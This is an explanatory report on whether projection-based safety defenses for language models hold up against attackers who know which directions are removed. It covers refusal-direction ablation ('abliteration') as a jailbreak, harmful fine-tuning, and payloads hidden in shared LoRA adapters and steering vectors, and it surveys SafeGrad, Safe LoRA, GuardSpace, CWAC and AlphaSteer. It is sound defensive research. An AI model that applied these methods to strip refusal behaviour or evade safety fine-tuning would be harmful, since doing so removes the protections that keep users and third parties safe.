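# Do safety defenses that project out a harmful direction survive attackers who know about the projection?

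## What is a projection defense, and what does an informed attacker know?

A projection defense is a safety method that removes a harmful direction from a language model's activations, gradients or weights, or confines changes to the model to a subspace that its designers judge safe. A direction is harmful if its presence is associated with harmful behaviour, such as complying with a request for malware or taking on a cruel persona. Removing it is a simple linear algebra operation that takes little compute, is exact, and affects only the directions the designers chose. An attacker who learns which directions those are can look for a way to produce the same harm using other directions.

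### Activations, gradients and weight updates

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers called an embedding. The numbers it computes on the way to an answer are its activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, every token has a running vector called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this stream as the sum of the token's embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map and adds its result back in. The stream can have hundreds of dimensions in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, so layers can pass information in separate subspaces. What a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it, so a single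 subtraction from the stream changes what every later layer reads.

Training changes the weights, the numbers in the matrices that the layers apply. A loss function measures how badly the model predicts the training text, and the gradient is the slope of that loss with respect to each weight. Stepping against the gradient lowers the loss. Researchers also compute the gradient with respect to an activation to see which way training pushes it. Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026) note in *Shifting the Gradient* that this push is indirect, because training can move activations only by changing weights.

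Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset, and the weight update ΔW is the total change it makes to a weight matrix. LoRA (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) is a fine-tuning method with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes the original matrix W₀ and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices, so the new matrix is W₀ + BA. B has only a few columns, and A has the same number of rows. In GPT-3, where the full matrices have up to 12,288 dimensions, Hu and colleagues found that one or two columns can be enough. Each column of B is a direction in the layer's output, and a finished LoRA update is convenient to project because it can change that output only within the span of those columns.

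### Behaviours as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction goes back to word embeddings, in which the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman". *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version, that networks represent all features as linear directions, from a weak version, that they represent some features that way. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Language models represent the days of the week in a circle, and the numbers they use in two-digit addition in a spiral. The weak version is very hard to refute, but it supports few predictions, because evidence about one feature in one model does not carry over to other features or models.

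How a researcher defines the feature matters as well. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello. Linear classifiers predicted from its activations whether stones were black or white with 62–75% accuracy, while classifiers for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99%. So a projection defense also depends on the empirical assumption that the behaviour is represented, in that model and at that layer, along the direction the designers picked.

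The usual way to find that line is a difference of means. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the residual stream just after the instruction. They then subtracted the mean activation for the harmless set, ν, from the mean for the harmful set, μ. They did this for every layer and several token positions, and kept the vector μ − ν that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, without otherwise changing the model much. In each of 13 chat models, one such direction was enough to control refusal.

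The same method works for character traits. Grant and colleagues prompted a model to answer questions in an "evil" persona and in an opposite one, then averaged the activations over each set of responses. The difference between the two averages is called a persona vector.

A difference of means captures whatever separates the two sets of text on average, which may include unintended differences. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, warns that the choice of prompts can contaminate the estimate. In the blog post *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, which preceded their paper, Arditi's team declined to say what their direction represents. It might represent "harm" or "danger", or nothing interpretable. A defender who removes an estimated direction may therefore be removing one that is close to the harmful direction but not the same.

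### The projection formula

Let r be the chosen direction, scaled to length one, and let x be any vector of the same size. The dot product x·r measures how far x extends along r. Projecting r out of x means subtracting exactly that much of r:

x′ = x − (x·r)r

The result has no component along r, so applying the projection again changes nothing. The projection is multiplication by I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. To remove several directions, the defender puts mutually perpendicular unit vectors in the columns of a matrix U and multiplies by I − UUᵀ. Estimated directions are rarely perpendicular, so the defender first replaces them with perpendicular vectors that span the same subspace. Here, the rank of a projection means the number of independent directions it removes, which is the number of columns in U. Linear algebra textbooks instead define rank as the number of dimensions the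 projection keeps. The projection doesn't change the orthogonal complement, which is everything perpendicular to the columns of U.

A three-dimensional case shows both halves of this. Take r = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and x = (5, 5, 2). The dot product is 3 + 4 + 0 = 7, so the projection subtracts 7r = (4.2, 5.6, 0) and leaves

x′ = (0.8, −0.6, 2)

The dot product of x′ with r is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, as expected. Suppose that a second direction, s = (0, 0, 1), can also set off the harmful behaviour. The component of x along s was 2 before the projection and is still 2 afterwards. A defender who knows about s can use a rank-two projection to remove both r and s, which leaves (0.8, −0.6, 0). This projection leaves only one dimension in a three-dimensional space, but it leaves 12,286 in a space of 12,288, and only experiments can show whether any of those can also set off the harmful behaviour.

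### Where a projection can act

The most direct place to project out r is the residual stream, while the model is answering. Arditi and colleagues subtract the component along r at every layer and every token position. This leaves the weights unchanged, but the subtraction has to be repeated each time the model runs.

A projection can also act on gradients during training. With several directions, the filtered gradient is g − U(Uᵀg), so each training step avoids the subspace that U spans. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) uses this formula to stop safety training from damaging a model's general ability. Defenses against harmful fine-tuning instead filter the gradient of the user's task so that it does less damage to safety. *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization* (2026) places SafeGrad and SPF in this group, along with SaLoRA and GuardSpace, which project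 low-rank updates into subspaces computed from the model's activations.

Multiplying a weight update by a projection on the left, as in (I − uuᵀ)ΔW, stops the update from changing the layer's output along the direction u, while multiplying on the right stops it from changing the output for certain inputs. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) multiplies on the right, projecting the update at each step so that the layer's output on a reference set of harmful prompts stays as it was before fine-tuning.

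Other methods apply the projection after training. *Safe LoRA* (2024) subtracts the weights of an unaligned model from those of an aligned one, treats the difference as a safety-related direction in weight space, and projects the finished LoRA update onto the subspace it defines. This is the "confine" form of a projection defense, which keeps the chosen subspace and discards the rest. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) studies the "remove" form on LoRA updates that contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger in the prompt sets off. Projecting the main trigger direction out of the LoRA matrix B suppressed the backdoor. But a projection applied once to a finished update does not limit later training, and one more epoch of fine-tuning reactivated the backdoor.

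The last place is a steering vector, which a user adds to a model's activations to change its behaviour without retraining, for instance to make it answer in Spanish. People share these vectors, and someone may have tampered with a shared one. In *Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*, Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) clean an untrusted vector v before use by replacing it with v − (v·r)r, where r is the refusal direction.

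### The same operation as an attack

Arditi and colleagues introduced their projection as a jailbreak. Removing the component along the refusal direction r from the residual stream leaves a model that answers harmful requests and otherwise works much as before. An attacker can get an identical effect without intervening while the model runs, by replacing every matrix W that writes to the residual stream with W − rrᵀW and treating any output biases the same way. This produces an ordinary model file that anyone can share. The practice is called "abliteration". According to Young, it takes a few hundred prompts and one GPU, automated tools for it are public, and many of the edited models are on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models.

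Projection can protect a model or attack it, depending on what it is applied to. Deleting the refusal direction from a model's own activations disables refusal, while deleting it from a third party's steering vector preserves refusal because the vector can no longer push the model along that direction. This report uses "projection defense" only for the protective use and calls the attack "refusal removal". Successful refusal removal is evidence about where a model represents refusal, but it does not by itself show whether a projection defense on the same model would work.

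### Four attackers

An informed attacker knows how the defense works, including which directions it removes and where in the model it removes them. An attack designed against a specific defense is called an adaptive attack, and security researchers generally treat adaptive attacks as the real test. Relying on secrecy would be unwise. If the weights are public, anyone can repeat the difference-of-means calculation on similar prompts and will probably find a direction close to the defender's. How an attacker can use this knowledge depends on what they can change.

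An attacker who can only send prompts can't change the model's activations directly, and a projection on the provider's servers runs on every request whatever the user knows about it. But an attacker who knows the projection can search for wording that still produces a harmful answer through directions it doesn't remove. With an open copy of the model, they can measure how close each attempt comes. Detection rules based on directions have the same problem. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) describes a defense that compares a prompt's hidden states with a "toxic" direction and a "jailbreak" direction, and flags the prompt only if both similarity scores pass a threshold. An attacker who knows this rule needs to lower only one of the two scores.

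Some companies fine-tune a model on a dataset that the customer uploads. *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2024) sets out the standard threat model, in which some percentage p of the dataset is harmful and the rest is normal. The customer may have included the harmful data on purpose or by accident. *Antibody* (2026) states explicitly that the dataset is the attack surface and that the provider fully controls the training. The provider can therefore enforce a projection at every training step, but it loses that control if it later hands over the trained weights.

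This attacker can use knowledge of the projection to pick examples whose gradients fall mostly in the orthogonal complement. That knowledge may add less than expected, because gradient descent searches that space anyway. *Safety Anchor* (2026) froze the A matrix of a LoRA update at eight different random settings and trained only B on harmful data. Harmful behaviour came back in all eight trials, along mutually perpendicular update directions that the optimiser found without guidance.

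Customers may also learn about the training process from the loss values that fine-tuning services report. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how these values can leak information, which attackers have used to optimise prompt injections (instructions hidden in text that a model will read). The same feedback could plausibly help someone probe a projection they cannot see.

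One kind of attacker publishes a **shared component** that other people install, such as a LoRA adapter (the small file that holds a LoRA update) or a steering vector. Public hubs hold hundreds of thousands of community adapters, and users often merge them after no more than a quick check, according to *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Steering vectors are shared less widely, but Aidakhmetov and colleagues note that Hugging Face hosts ready-made ones and that llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, loads one with a single command-line option. In their scenario, the attacker has full access to the open model and publishes the example texts, the vector computed from them, a recommended strength, and a certificate that the computation was correct. The certificate is accurate because the attacker has hidden the payload in the texts.

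An attacker of this kind who knows about the projection can build the component so that its harmful part lies outside the removed direction, or overlaps with it too little to raise an alarm. The attacker must do this before publishing the component and cannot control what happens afterwards. The person who installs it can still apply the projection to it, if they choose to and have a usable estimate of the direction.

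An attacker who has the model's weights can disable the projection. If it is code that runs at inference or during training, they can delete it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that malicious users of open-weight models can remove such code, fine-tune the model for harmful purposes, and undo earlier safety training. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) adds that attackers can edit activations or weights directly, without fine-tuning.

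A developer can fold a projection into the weights before release, so that the attacker has no line of code to delete. The model's matrices then no longer write to the removed direction, and the attacker cannot recover the lost component from the edited matrices alone. They can still add a vector along that direction while the model runs, or train the matrices to write there again. Knowing r makes this quicker but isn't necessary. Against someone with the weights, a projection can at most make an attack harder. The projection stays in place only against the other three attackers, who have to work around it.

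## How do the main projection defenses work?

Most projection defenses address harmful fine-tuning on customers' data. Some subtract the part of a training step that works against safety. Others allow only changes within a subspace judged safe, or only changes that leave the model's computations on a sample of harmful prompts unchanged. AlphaSteer, described last, addresses harmful prompts instead of harmful training data. It uses a projection to keep a safety intervention from affecting harmless prompts.

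The papers measure harm in two ways. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that the model answers, and some papers estimate it by searching each reply for stock refusal phrases. The harmful score is the percentage of replies flagged as unsafe by a moderation classifier, a separate model trained to recognise unsafe text. Phrase matching counts a rambling, useless reply as a successful attack, so the two measures can give different results for the same model. The papers also use different models and data, so their numbers are comparable only within a paper.

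### Gradient surgery

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, compute two gradients at every training step. The first, g_user, comes from a batch of the customer's data. The second, g_align, comes from a batch of trusted safety examples, which are harmful prompts that the model should refuse. If the dot product of the two is negative, a step that improves the customer's task makes the model less safe. SafeGrad then subtracts the conflicting part:

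g′ = g_user − (g_user · g_align / ‖g_align‖²) g_align

This is the projection formula for a direction whose length is not one. If the dot product is zero or positive, the method leaves g_user unchanged. In both cases, it then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ (1 by default), and takes the step.

The removed direction changes at every step because g_align depends on the current weights and the batch, so an attacker has no fixed vector to look up. They would have to guess the gradients from the provider's safety examples throughout training.

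Yi and colleagues use a safety loss that penalises any difference between the model's output probabilities on the safety prompts and those of a frozen copy of the original model. They measure this difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Ordinary fine-tuning would instead reward the model for producing one particular refusal.

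The main test of SafeGrad used Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples from SST-2, a sentiment classification task, with 5% to 25% of them replaced by harmful ones. The harmful score averaged 49.36 without a defense and 4.02 with SafeGrad, where it hardly rose with the share of harmful data. Accuracy on the task fell from 94.29% to 93.71%. Mixing safety examples into the customer's data worked about as well at 5% harmful data, but its harmful score reached 37.50 at 25%. SafeGrad gave similar results on Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. It used almost four times as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, mainly because it keeps a frozen copy of the model.

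It is less clear how much of this comes from the projection. Yi and colleagues report a cosine similarity of −0.05 between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient when a quarter of the data is harmful, and −0.16 when all of it is. Even in the second case, the projection subtracts a component only 16% as long as the customer's gradient and leaves a gradient about 99% as long as the original. A similarity of −0.16 is far stronger than chance would produce in a space with so many dimensions, but most of the harmful gradient is perpendicular to the safety gradient and passes through. The added safety gradient probably accounts for much of the effect. With only ten safety examples, the harmful score was 4.60 using the KL loss and 31.50 using the ordinary one, although both runs used the same projection.

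*SPARD* (2026) applies a related correction to the weights instead of the gradient. The model first takes an ordinary step on the customer's data. The method then measures the loss ℓ on a batch of safety data and does nothing if ℓ is at or below a limit τ. If ℓ is too high, it moves the weights to the nearest point at which a linear estimate of the safety loss meets the limit. With g as the gradient of the safety loss, the shortest such move is

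−((ℓ − τ)/‖g‖²) g

The points that meet the linear limit form a half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat boundary, and this method projects onto it. It does so only when the measured safety loss is too high, whereas SafeGrad acts whenever two gradients conflict, even if the model is still safe. The correction is exact only for the linear estimate, which gets less accurate as the move gets longer, so the algorithm limits the length of the move.

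### Safe LoRA and the alignment matrix

*Safe LoRA* appeared in 2024, and later papers use it as a standard comparison. It needs no safety examples at all, only the difference between aligned and unaligned weights, which it takes layer by layer:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

Developers of open models often release both a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model made from it, so V takes almost no computation. Using a base model with no safety training gave nearly the same results as using a chat model deliberately made unsafe with harmful data.

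The assumption is that V, the difference between a base model and a chat model, points towards safety. But V also includes everything else the developer taught the chat model, such as following instructions and holding a conversation. A subspace built from V will therefore contain much that is unrelated to refusing harmful requests, and it may miss parts of safety that the base model already had.

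The textbook projector onto the columns of V is

Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

and the projected update is ĈΔW. This formula has an odd consequence. The inverse exists only if the columns of V are independent, and if V is also square, as it is for the attention matrices that the paper adapts in Llama-2-7B, then Ĉ is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. The paper nevertheless reports a large safety gain with this version, so the actual computation must have departed from the formula somewhere, perhaps through rounding.

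The main experiments use a faster substitute:

C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F

where ‖V‖_F is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It took 0.0086 seconds to compute instead of 2.17, and mostly gave better results. Strictly speaking, C is not a projection, because applying it twice is different from applying it once. A projection multiplies each direction by either 0 or 1, while C multiplies it by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is the strength of V along that direction (its singular value). These factors add up to ‖V‖_F over all 4,096 output dimensions. Unless the two models differ enormously, most of the factors are far below 1, and C shrinks the update as well as turning it.

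Applying C to every layer can damage the customer's task, so the method checks how much C would change each update. It computes the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW, treating each matrix as one long vector, and replaces ΔW with CΔW only if the similarity is below a threshold τ. Otherwise, the layer keeps its entire update, including any part outside the subspace. About 11% of the adapted matrices needed projecting in Llama-2-7B-Chat and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

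In the best-known result, fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on only harmful data (100 examples) raised attack success from 3.03% to 95.76%, and Safe LoRA brought it back to 3.03% by projecting every adapted layer. The repaired model matched the original almost exactly on attack success, harmfulness and general chat quality. Because the data contained no useful task to preserve, the test can't show whether Safe LoRA did anything more than deleting the whole fine-tuning update would have done.

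A second, more informative test mixed the same 100 harmful examples with 1,000 examples of dialogue summarisation. Projecting seven matrices reduced attack success from 45.45% to 8.79%, while the summarisation score fell only from 50.66% to 49.79%. The original model scored 34% on summarisation. Safe LoRA also helped when the customer had no bad intent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a dataset of about 50,000 harmless instructions, raised attack success to 86.67%, and the projection cut this to 6.67%.

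None of these tests involved an attacker who knew C or τ. *Safe LoRA* acknowledges that attackers might use the method's transparency to adapt their attacks and get around it.

### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of deleting

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, start from the same difference V but soften what happens to the rest of the update. A weight matrix turns inputs into outputs, so they build one projector for each side. P_L covers the main output directions of V and P_R covers its main input directions, with enough directions on each side to account for 95% of V's energy (the sum of its squared singular values). The two projectors split a LoRA update ΔW₀ into four blocks:

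- P_L ΔW₀ P_R, which is inside the subspace on both sides
- P_L ΔW₀ (I − P_R), which is inside on the output side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW₀ P_R, which is inside on the input side only
- (I − P_L) ΔW₀ (I − P_R), which is outside on both sides.

CSULoRA then finds a new update that stays close to ΔW₀, with a penalty λ_b on the energy in each block b that is at least partly outside. Because the blocks are perpendicular to each other, each can be solved separately by setting the derivative to zero. The block that is inside on both sides stays unchanged, and each of the others is multiplied by 1/(1 + λ_b).

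The penalty depends on how large the block is compared with the rest of the update. With E_b for the energy of a block, E_LR for the energy of the fully inside block and E_total for the sum of all four,

λ_b = E_b / (E_LR + 0.05 E_total)

Suppose 10% of the energy is fully inside the subspace and 60% is in a block fully outside it. The denominator is 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15, so λ_b = 4 for the outside block, which shrinks to a fifth of its size. A smaller block with 10% of the energy keeps 60% of its size. Because of the constant 0.05, the penalty can never exceed 20, so even an update completely outside the subspace keeps 1/21 of its size, or about 5%. Multiplying the whole update by ten leaves the penalties unchanged, so the part that survives is also ten times larger.

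After this shrinking, the method computes the closest matrix with the original LoRA rank, so that the corrected adapter has the same shape as the old one.

The tests used 19,000 harmless instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. On Llama-3.2-3B, attack success was 2.69% before fine-tuning, 60.58% after plain LoRA and 1.73% after CSULoRA. The score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, was lower with CSULoRA than with plain LoRA (79.20% versus 82.96%) but still well above the 73.57% before fine-tuning. On Gemma-3-4B, using CSULoRA instead of plain LoRA reduced attack success from 48.85% to 1.35% and slightly raised the IFEval score.

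Marchenko Breneur and colleagues also ran Safe LoRA on the same data, using its released default threshold of 0.5. It cut attack success to 4.04% on Gemma but left it at 62.12% on Llama, slightly worse than no defense. So a threshold that works on one model can fail on another, even when no attacker is trying to exploit it. CSULoRA has no such threshold, but results from two small models, one random seed and a phrase-matching test are weak evidence that it is generally more reliable. None of the unsafe data was chosen to get past either defense. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues call CSULoRA's subspace "only a proxy" that may be noisy or incomplete, and say the method gives no formal guarantee of safe behaviour.

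### GuardSpace: updates that harmful prompts cannot trigger

GuardSpace, the method in *A Guardrail for Safety Preservation* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), records the model's internal activity when it refuses harmful prompts, then forbids any update that would change that activity. This is a more direct guide to safety than weight differences.

They run a set of harmful prompts through the aligned model and collect the inputs that each layer receives as the columns of a matrix X. They want an update ΔW for which ΔW X = 0, because the layer then produces the same outputs on those inputs as before. The directions that allow this form the null space of X: every vector in it is perpendicular to every column of X. X has a column for every token of every prompt, so it is more convenient to work with the smaller square matrix XXᵀ, which has the same null space. GuardSpace computes its eigenvectors,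 keeps those with eigenvalue zero as the columns of a matrix Q̂, and forms the projector

P = Q̂Q̂ᵀ

During training, the LoRA update is BAP instead of BA. For any sampled input x, Px = 0, so BAPx = 0 whatever values B and A take. Training on the customer's data can therefore change B and A without changing the layer's output for the sampled inputs.

For example, suppose a layer has three inputs and the sampled harmful prompts produce the activations (1, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 0). The projector keeps only the third coordinate, so fine-tuning can change a row of the weight matrix only by a vector of the form (0, 0, c). The layer's response to both sampled prompts stays the same because their third coordinate is zero. But fine-tuning can still change the row's output for a new harmful prompt with activation (1, 1, 0.5), by 0.5c.

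GuardSpace also changes where training starts. Ordinary LoRA starts from an update of zero. Zhang and colleagues instead split each weight matrix into components ranked by how much they matter for the harmful prompts, freeze the important ones, and build the trainable matrices from the 128 least important.

GuardSpace was tested by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on sentiment, news-topic and arithmetic tasks with harmful examples mixed in. The harmful score averaged 40.53 with plain LoRA and 2.40 with GuardSpace, the same as before fine-tuning. GuardSpace's average task accuracy was also slightly higher than LoRA's. On the arithmetic task, GSM8K, GuardSpace's harmful score stayed at or below 3.60 as the share of harmful data rose from 0 to 20%, while Safe LoRA's reached 40.80.

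Most of the protection here comes from the projector. On GSM8K, removing it raised the harmful score from 3.60 to 52.00, close to the 56.00 of plain LoRA. Removing the special starting point raised it only to 5.20.

The harmful score also depended on the number of sampled prompts. It was 24.8% with 120 prompts and fell to between 4% and 6% above 220, where adding more prompts helped little. Zhang and colleagues expect the protection to extend to unseen harmful data if the sampled prompts cover enough patterns of malicious intent, but none of their tests used training data written to fall outside those patterns.

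### Constraining weights and activations together

*Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* argues that a null-space projection on the weights is not enough. Its method, CWAC (coupled weight and activation constraints), adds a penalty on changes to the activations. The argument starts from a layer with weights W₀ and input h₀. If fine-tuning changes the weights by ΔW and the input by Δh, then, leaving out the term in which both changes multiply each other, the input to the layer's activation function changes by about

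W₀Δh + ΔW h₀

Constraining the weights controls the second term, but the first can still grow because changes elsewhere in the network alter this layer's input. Constraining the activations controls the first term only for the prompts on which they were measured. Other prompts produce different activations, and an unconstrained ΔW can change the layer's response to those activations.

This matters in practice because CWAC projects only one matrix per layer, the output matrix of the feed-forward block (the part of a transformer layer that processes each token separately). Updates to other parts of the model can therefore change the inputs to the protected matrices. If every trainable matrix had an exact null-space constraint for the same prompts, the activations for those prompts could not drift, because each layer would pass the same output to the next. The case for the second constraint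 is therefore strongest when the first covers only some matrices or is approximate.

CWAC's method is also approximate. Real prompts produce a little variation in almost every direction, so the eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero. CWAC treats every eigenvalue below a small threshold as zero, which means the outputs on sampled prompts change slightly.

To constrain the activations, CWAC uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. The autoencoder was trained on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model had refused. During fine-tuning, CWAC repeatedly runs held-out harmful prompts through the model and penalises the squared difference between the features' current and original values. Unlike the projection, this penalty can be outweighed if changing the features reduces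 the loss on the customer's task enough.

Across the same three tasks, CWAC reduced the average harmful score from 52.45 to 10.81 on Llama-2-7B, from 66.03 to 9.77 on Llama-3-8B and from 42.23 to 10.05 on Gemma-2-9B. On Mistral-7B, the average with CWAC was still 24.22. The projection and the penalty each beat most of the earlier defenses when used alone, and the combination did best on all four models.

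The defense weakened as the share of harmful data grew, even though the data wasn't designed to defeat it. On Llama-2-7B and SST-2, the harmful score was 10.50 with 5% harmful data and 30.78 with 50%, compared with 82.02 for undefended fine-tuning. Increasing the learning rate to 10⁻⁴ also raised the score, from about 35 to 68. Customers can't change the learning rate in this setting because the provider chooses it, but the result shows that the constraints weaken under aggressive training. The paper leaves more advanced jailbreaks to future work.

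### AlphaSteer: a null space for harmless prompts

The methods described so far protect a model from its training data. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) instead defends against jailbreak prompts by changing the model's activations while it answers, without changing its weights. It builds on steering with a refusal vector r, which here is the difference between the model's mean activations on prompts it refused and on prompts it answered.

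Adding r to everything stops attacks but ruins the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, it blocked all the attacks in the tests, while the average score on four benchmarks of ordinary usefulness fell from 67.1 to 29.1. AlphaSteer replaces the fixed vector with one that depends on the prompt. Given an activation h, it computes

h′ = h + λΔh

where Δ is now a matrix and λ sets the strength. The goal is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to r for harmful ones.

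Sheng and colleagues first use activations from 14,000 harmless prompts to build a null-space projector P̂, which removes the directions in which those activations mainly vary. They write Δ as Δ̃P̂, so that a typical harmless activation becomes almost zero before Δ̃ acts on it. They then fit Δ̃ by regression on about 2,000 harmful prompts, bringing Δ̃P̂h as close to r as possible, with a penalty on large matrices to avoid overfitting. The best Δ̃ has an exact formula, so the method needs no gradient training.

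The 14,000 activations leave hardly any direction in the 4,096-dimensional space completely unused. The method therefore treats the smallest eigenvalues as zero, as CWAC does, so harmless prompts get a small push instead of none.

Sheng and colleagues tested seven published jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions. AlphaSteer raised the average refusal rate from 48.00% to 91.93% on Llama-3.1-8B, from 20.57% to 97.29% on Qwen2.5-7B, and from 24.69% to 98.20% on Gemma-2-9B. The average usefulness score changed by less than two points on each model.

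The projection keeps the model useful on harmless prompts, but it can also weaken the defense against harmful ones. P̂ removes the directions that harmless prompts use, so a harmful prompt whose activation lies mostly along those directions gets little steering. This may explain AlphaSteer's weakest result. On Llama, it stopped only 63% of attacks that hide the request in a cipher, while adding the fixed refusal vector r stopped all of them. Since r was strong enough to stop these attacks, the matrix presumably produced too little of it when AlphaSteer failed.

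An informed attacker would deliberately look for prompts of this kind. All seven jailbreak methods predate AlphaSteer, and Sheng and colleagues do not describe tuning any of them to the steering matrix. Two of the methods, GCG and PAIR, automatically search for prompts that work on a given model, so a natural next step would be to run them against the steered model.

### The attackers in these tests

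The table lists what each method projects and the hardest attack tested in its paper. None of these attacks used data or prompts chosen with the projector in mind.

| Method | What it projects | Source of the direction or subspace | Attack tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeGrad, Yi and colleagues | The customer's gradient, at steps where it conflicts with safety | Gradient on 100 trusted safety examples | Up to 25% harmful training data |
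| *Safe LoRA* | The finished LoRA update, in selected layers | Aligned weights minus base weights | 100 harmful examples, alone or with 1,000 harmless ones |
| CSULoRA, Marchenko Breneur and colleagues | The finished LoRA update, on both its input and output sides | Aligned weights minus base weights | 5% harmful training data |
| GuardSpace, Zhang and colleagues | The LoRA update, throughout training | Activations on 520 harmful prompts | Up to 20% harmful training data |
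| CWAC, *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* | Gradients of the feed-forward output matrices | Activations on harmful prompts that the model refused | Up to 50% harmful training data |
| AlphaSteer, Sheng and colleagues | The matrix that produces the steering vector | Activations on 14,000 harmless prompts | Seven existing jailbreak methods |

Raising the share of harmful data makes an attack stronger, but it doesn't test the defense against an informed attacker, because a customer who uploads more of the same examples is only pushing harder in directions the defense already covers.

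### The shared assumption

Each of these methods estimates a direction or subspace from a sample and relies on that estimate to cover the harm an attacker will seek. The sample may be 100 safety examples, a few hundred harmful prompts or a single pair of models. AlphaSteer needs harmless prompts that represent ordinary use as well as harmful prompts that represent attacks.

There is some evidence that a modest sample of harmful prompts can be enough to build an effective projector. Zhang and colleagues built the GuardSpace projector from each of three collections of harmful prompts, and from a mixture of them, and the results varied only slightly. This suggests that ordinary harmful requests have a lot in common inside the model, so a defender doesn't need to anticipate each one.

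The tests are less demanding when the attack and the defense use data from the same source. In the SafeGrad experiments, the harmful training examples and the trusted safety examples came from an enriched version of the BeaverTails dataset, and the test prompts also came from BeaverTails. The AlphaSteer experiments took test questions and some of the harmful training prompts from AdvBench, another dataset, although Sheng and colleagues removed near-duplicates. Results like these show that a subspace estimated from one part of a dataset covers the rest of it, but an attacker can use data from elsewhere.

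Null-space methods multiply the gradient of each protected weight matrix on the right by a projection P. The gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, one for each token, where x is the layer's input and δ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The projection turns each term into δ(Px)ᵀ. If a harmful example's activations lie entirely within the sampled subspace, Px = 0 and the example does not change the protected matrix. An example with activations partly outside the subspace still has an effect, which grows with the part outside.

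*Safety Anchor* argues more generally that such an opening nearly always exists. If a defense blocks a subspace, a randomly chosen LoRA direction will almost surely have a component outside it, so an optimiser that starts there still has a gradient to follow. This requires the harmful loss to have some slope outside the blocked subspace, and it guarantees only that training can start to reduce that loss. How harmful the model can become depends on whether the remaining directions can produce the same behaviour. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues cite work that casts doubt on whether safety has a separate linear subspace at all.

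## What does projection guarantee mathematically?

Projecting out r removes the component along r from every activation, even when the attacker knows r. A computation that depends only on that component will therefore give the same result for every input. But the guarantee covers only one direction at one point in the model. Other directions may carry the same information, and later layers may use them.

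Much of what researchers know about projection's mathematical guarantees comes from concept erasure, a field that tries to remove information such as gender or race from the vectors that represent text. Researchers usually test a projection by training a classifier on the projected vectors to see whether it can still recover the concept. This classifier resembles an informed attacker because it can use any information the projection left behind.

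### The gender direction

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied word embeddings trained on Google News, in which each word has a fixed vector of 300 numbers. They subtracted one vector from the other in ten word pairs, such as "she" and "he", and found that a single direction explained most of the variation among the differences. They projected this direction out of words that should be neutral, such as "nurse", and adjusted the gendered pairs so that the two words in each pair differed only along it. These two changes provably make every neutral word as close to "he" as to "she".

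The proof does not cover how close the neutral words are to each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues noticed this problem and called it indirect bias. For example, in the original embedding, "receptionist" is closer to "softball" than to "football", probably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations.

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, measured how much gender information remained after the projection. They clustered the projected vectors of the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups, without labels. The groups matched the words' original bias with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before the projection. A classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.88% accuracy, down from 98.25%.

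Projection had this limited effect because it hardly changes most distances between words. Words with similar associations are close in many dimensions, so removing one leaves them close. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it". Their clustering algorithm, k-means, assigns each vector to the nearer of two centres, so a flat boundary separates the two groups. A linear rule could therefore still recover gender using a direction other than the one Bolukbasi and colleagues removed.

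### Blocking every linear predictor

One response is to keep removing directions. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) did this in *Null It Out*, using a method called iterative null-space projection. They trained a linear classifier to predict gender, projected out the direction it used, and repeated this on the result for 35 rounds. The accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%. The choice of directions also mattered. Removing ten learned directions lowered accuracy to 54.4%, but removing ten directions taken from word pairs like "she" and "he" lowered it only to 80.7%.

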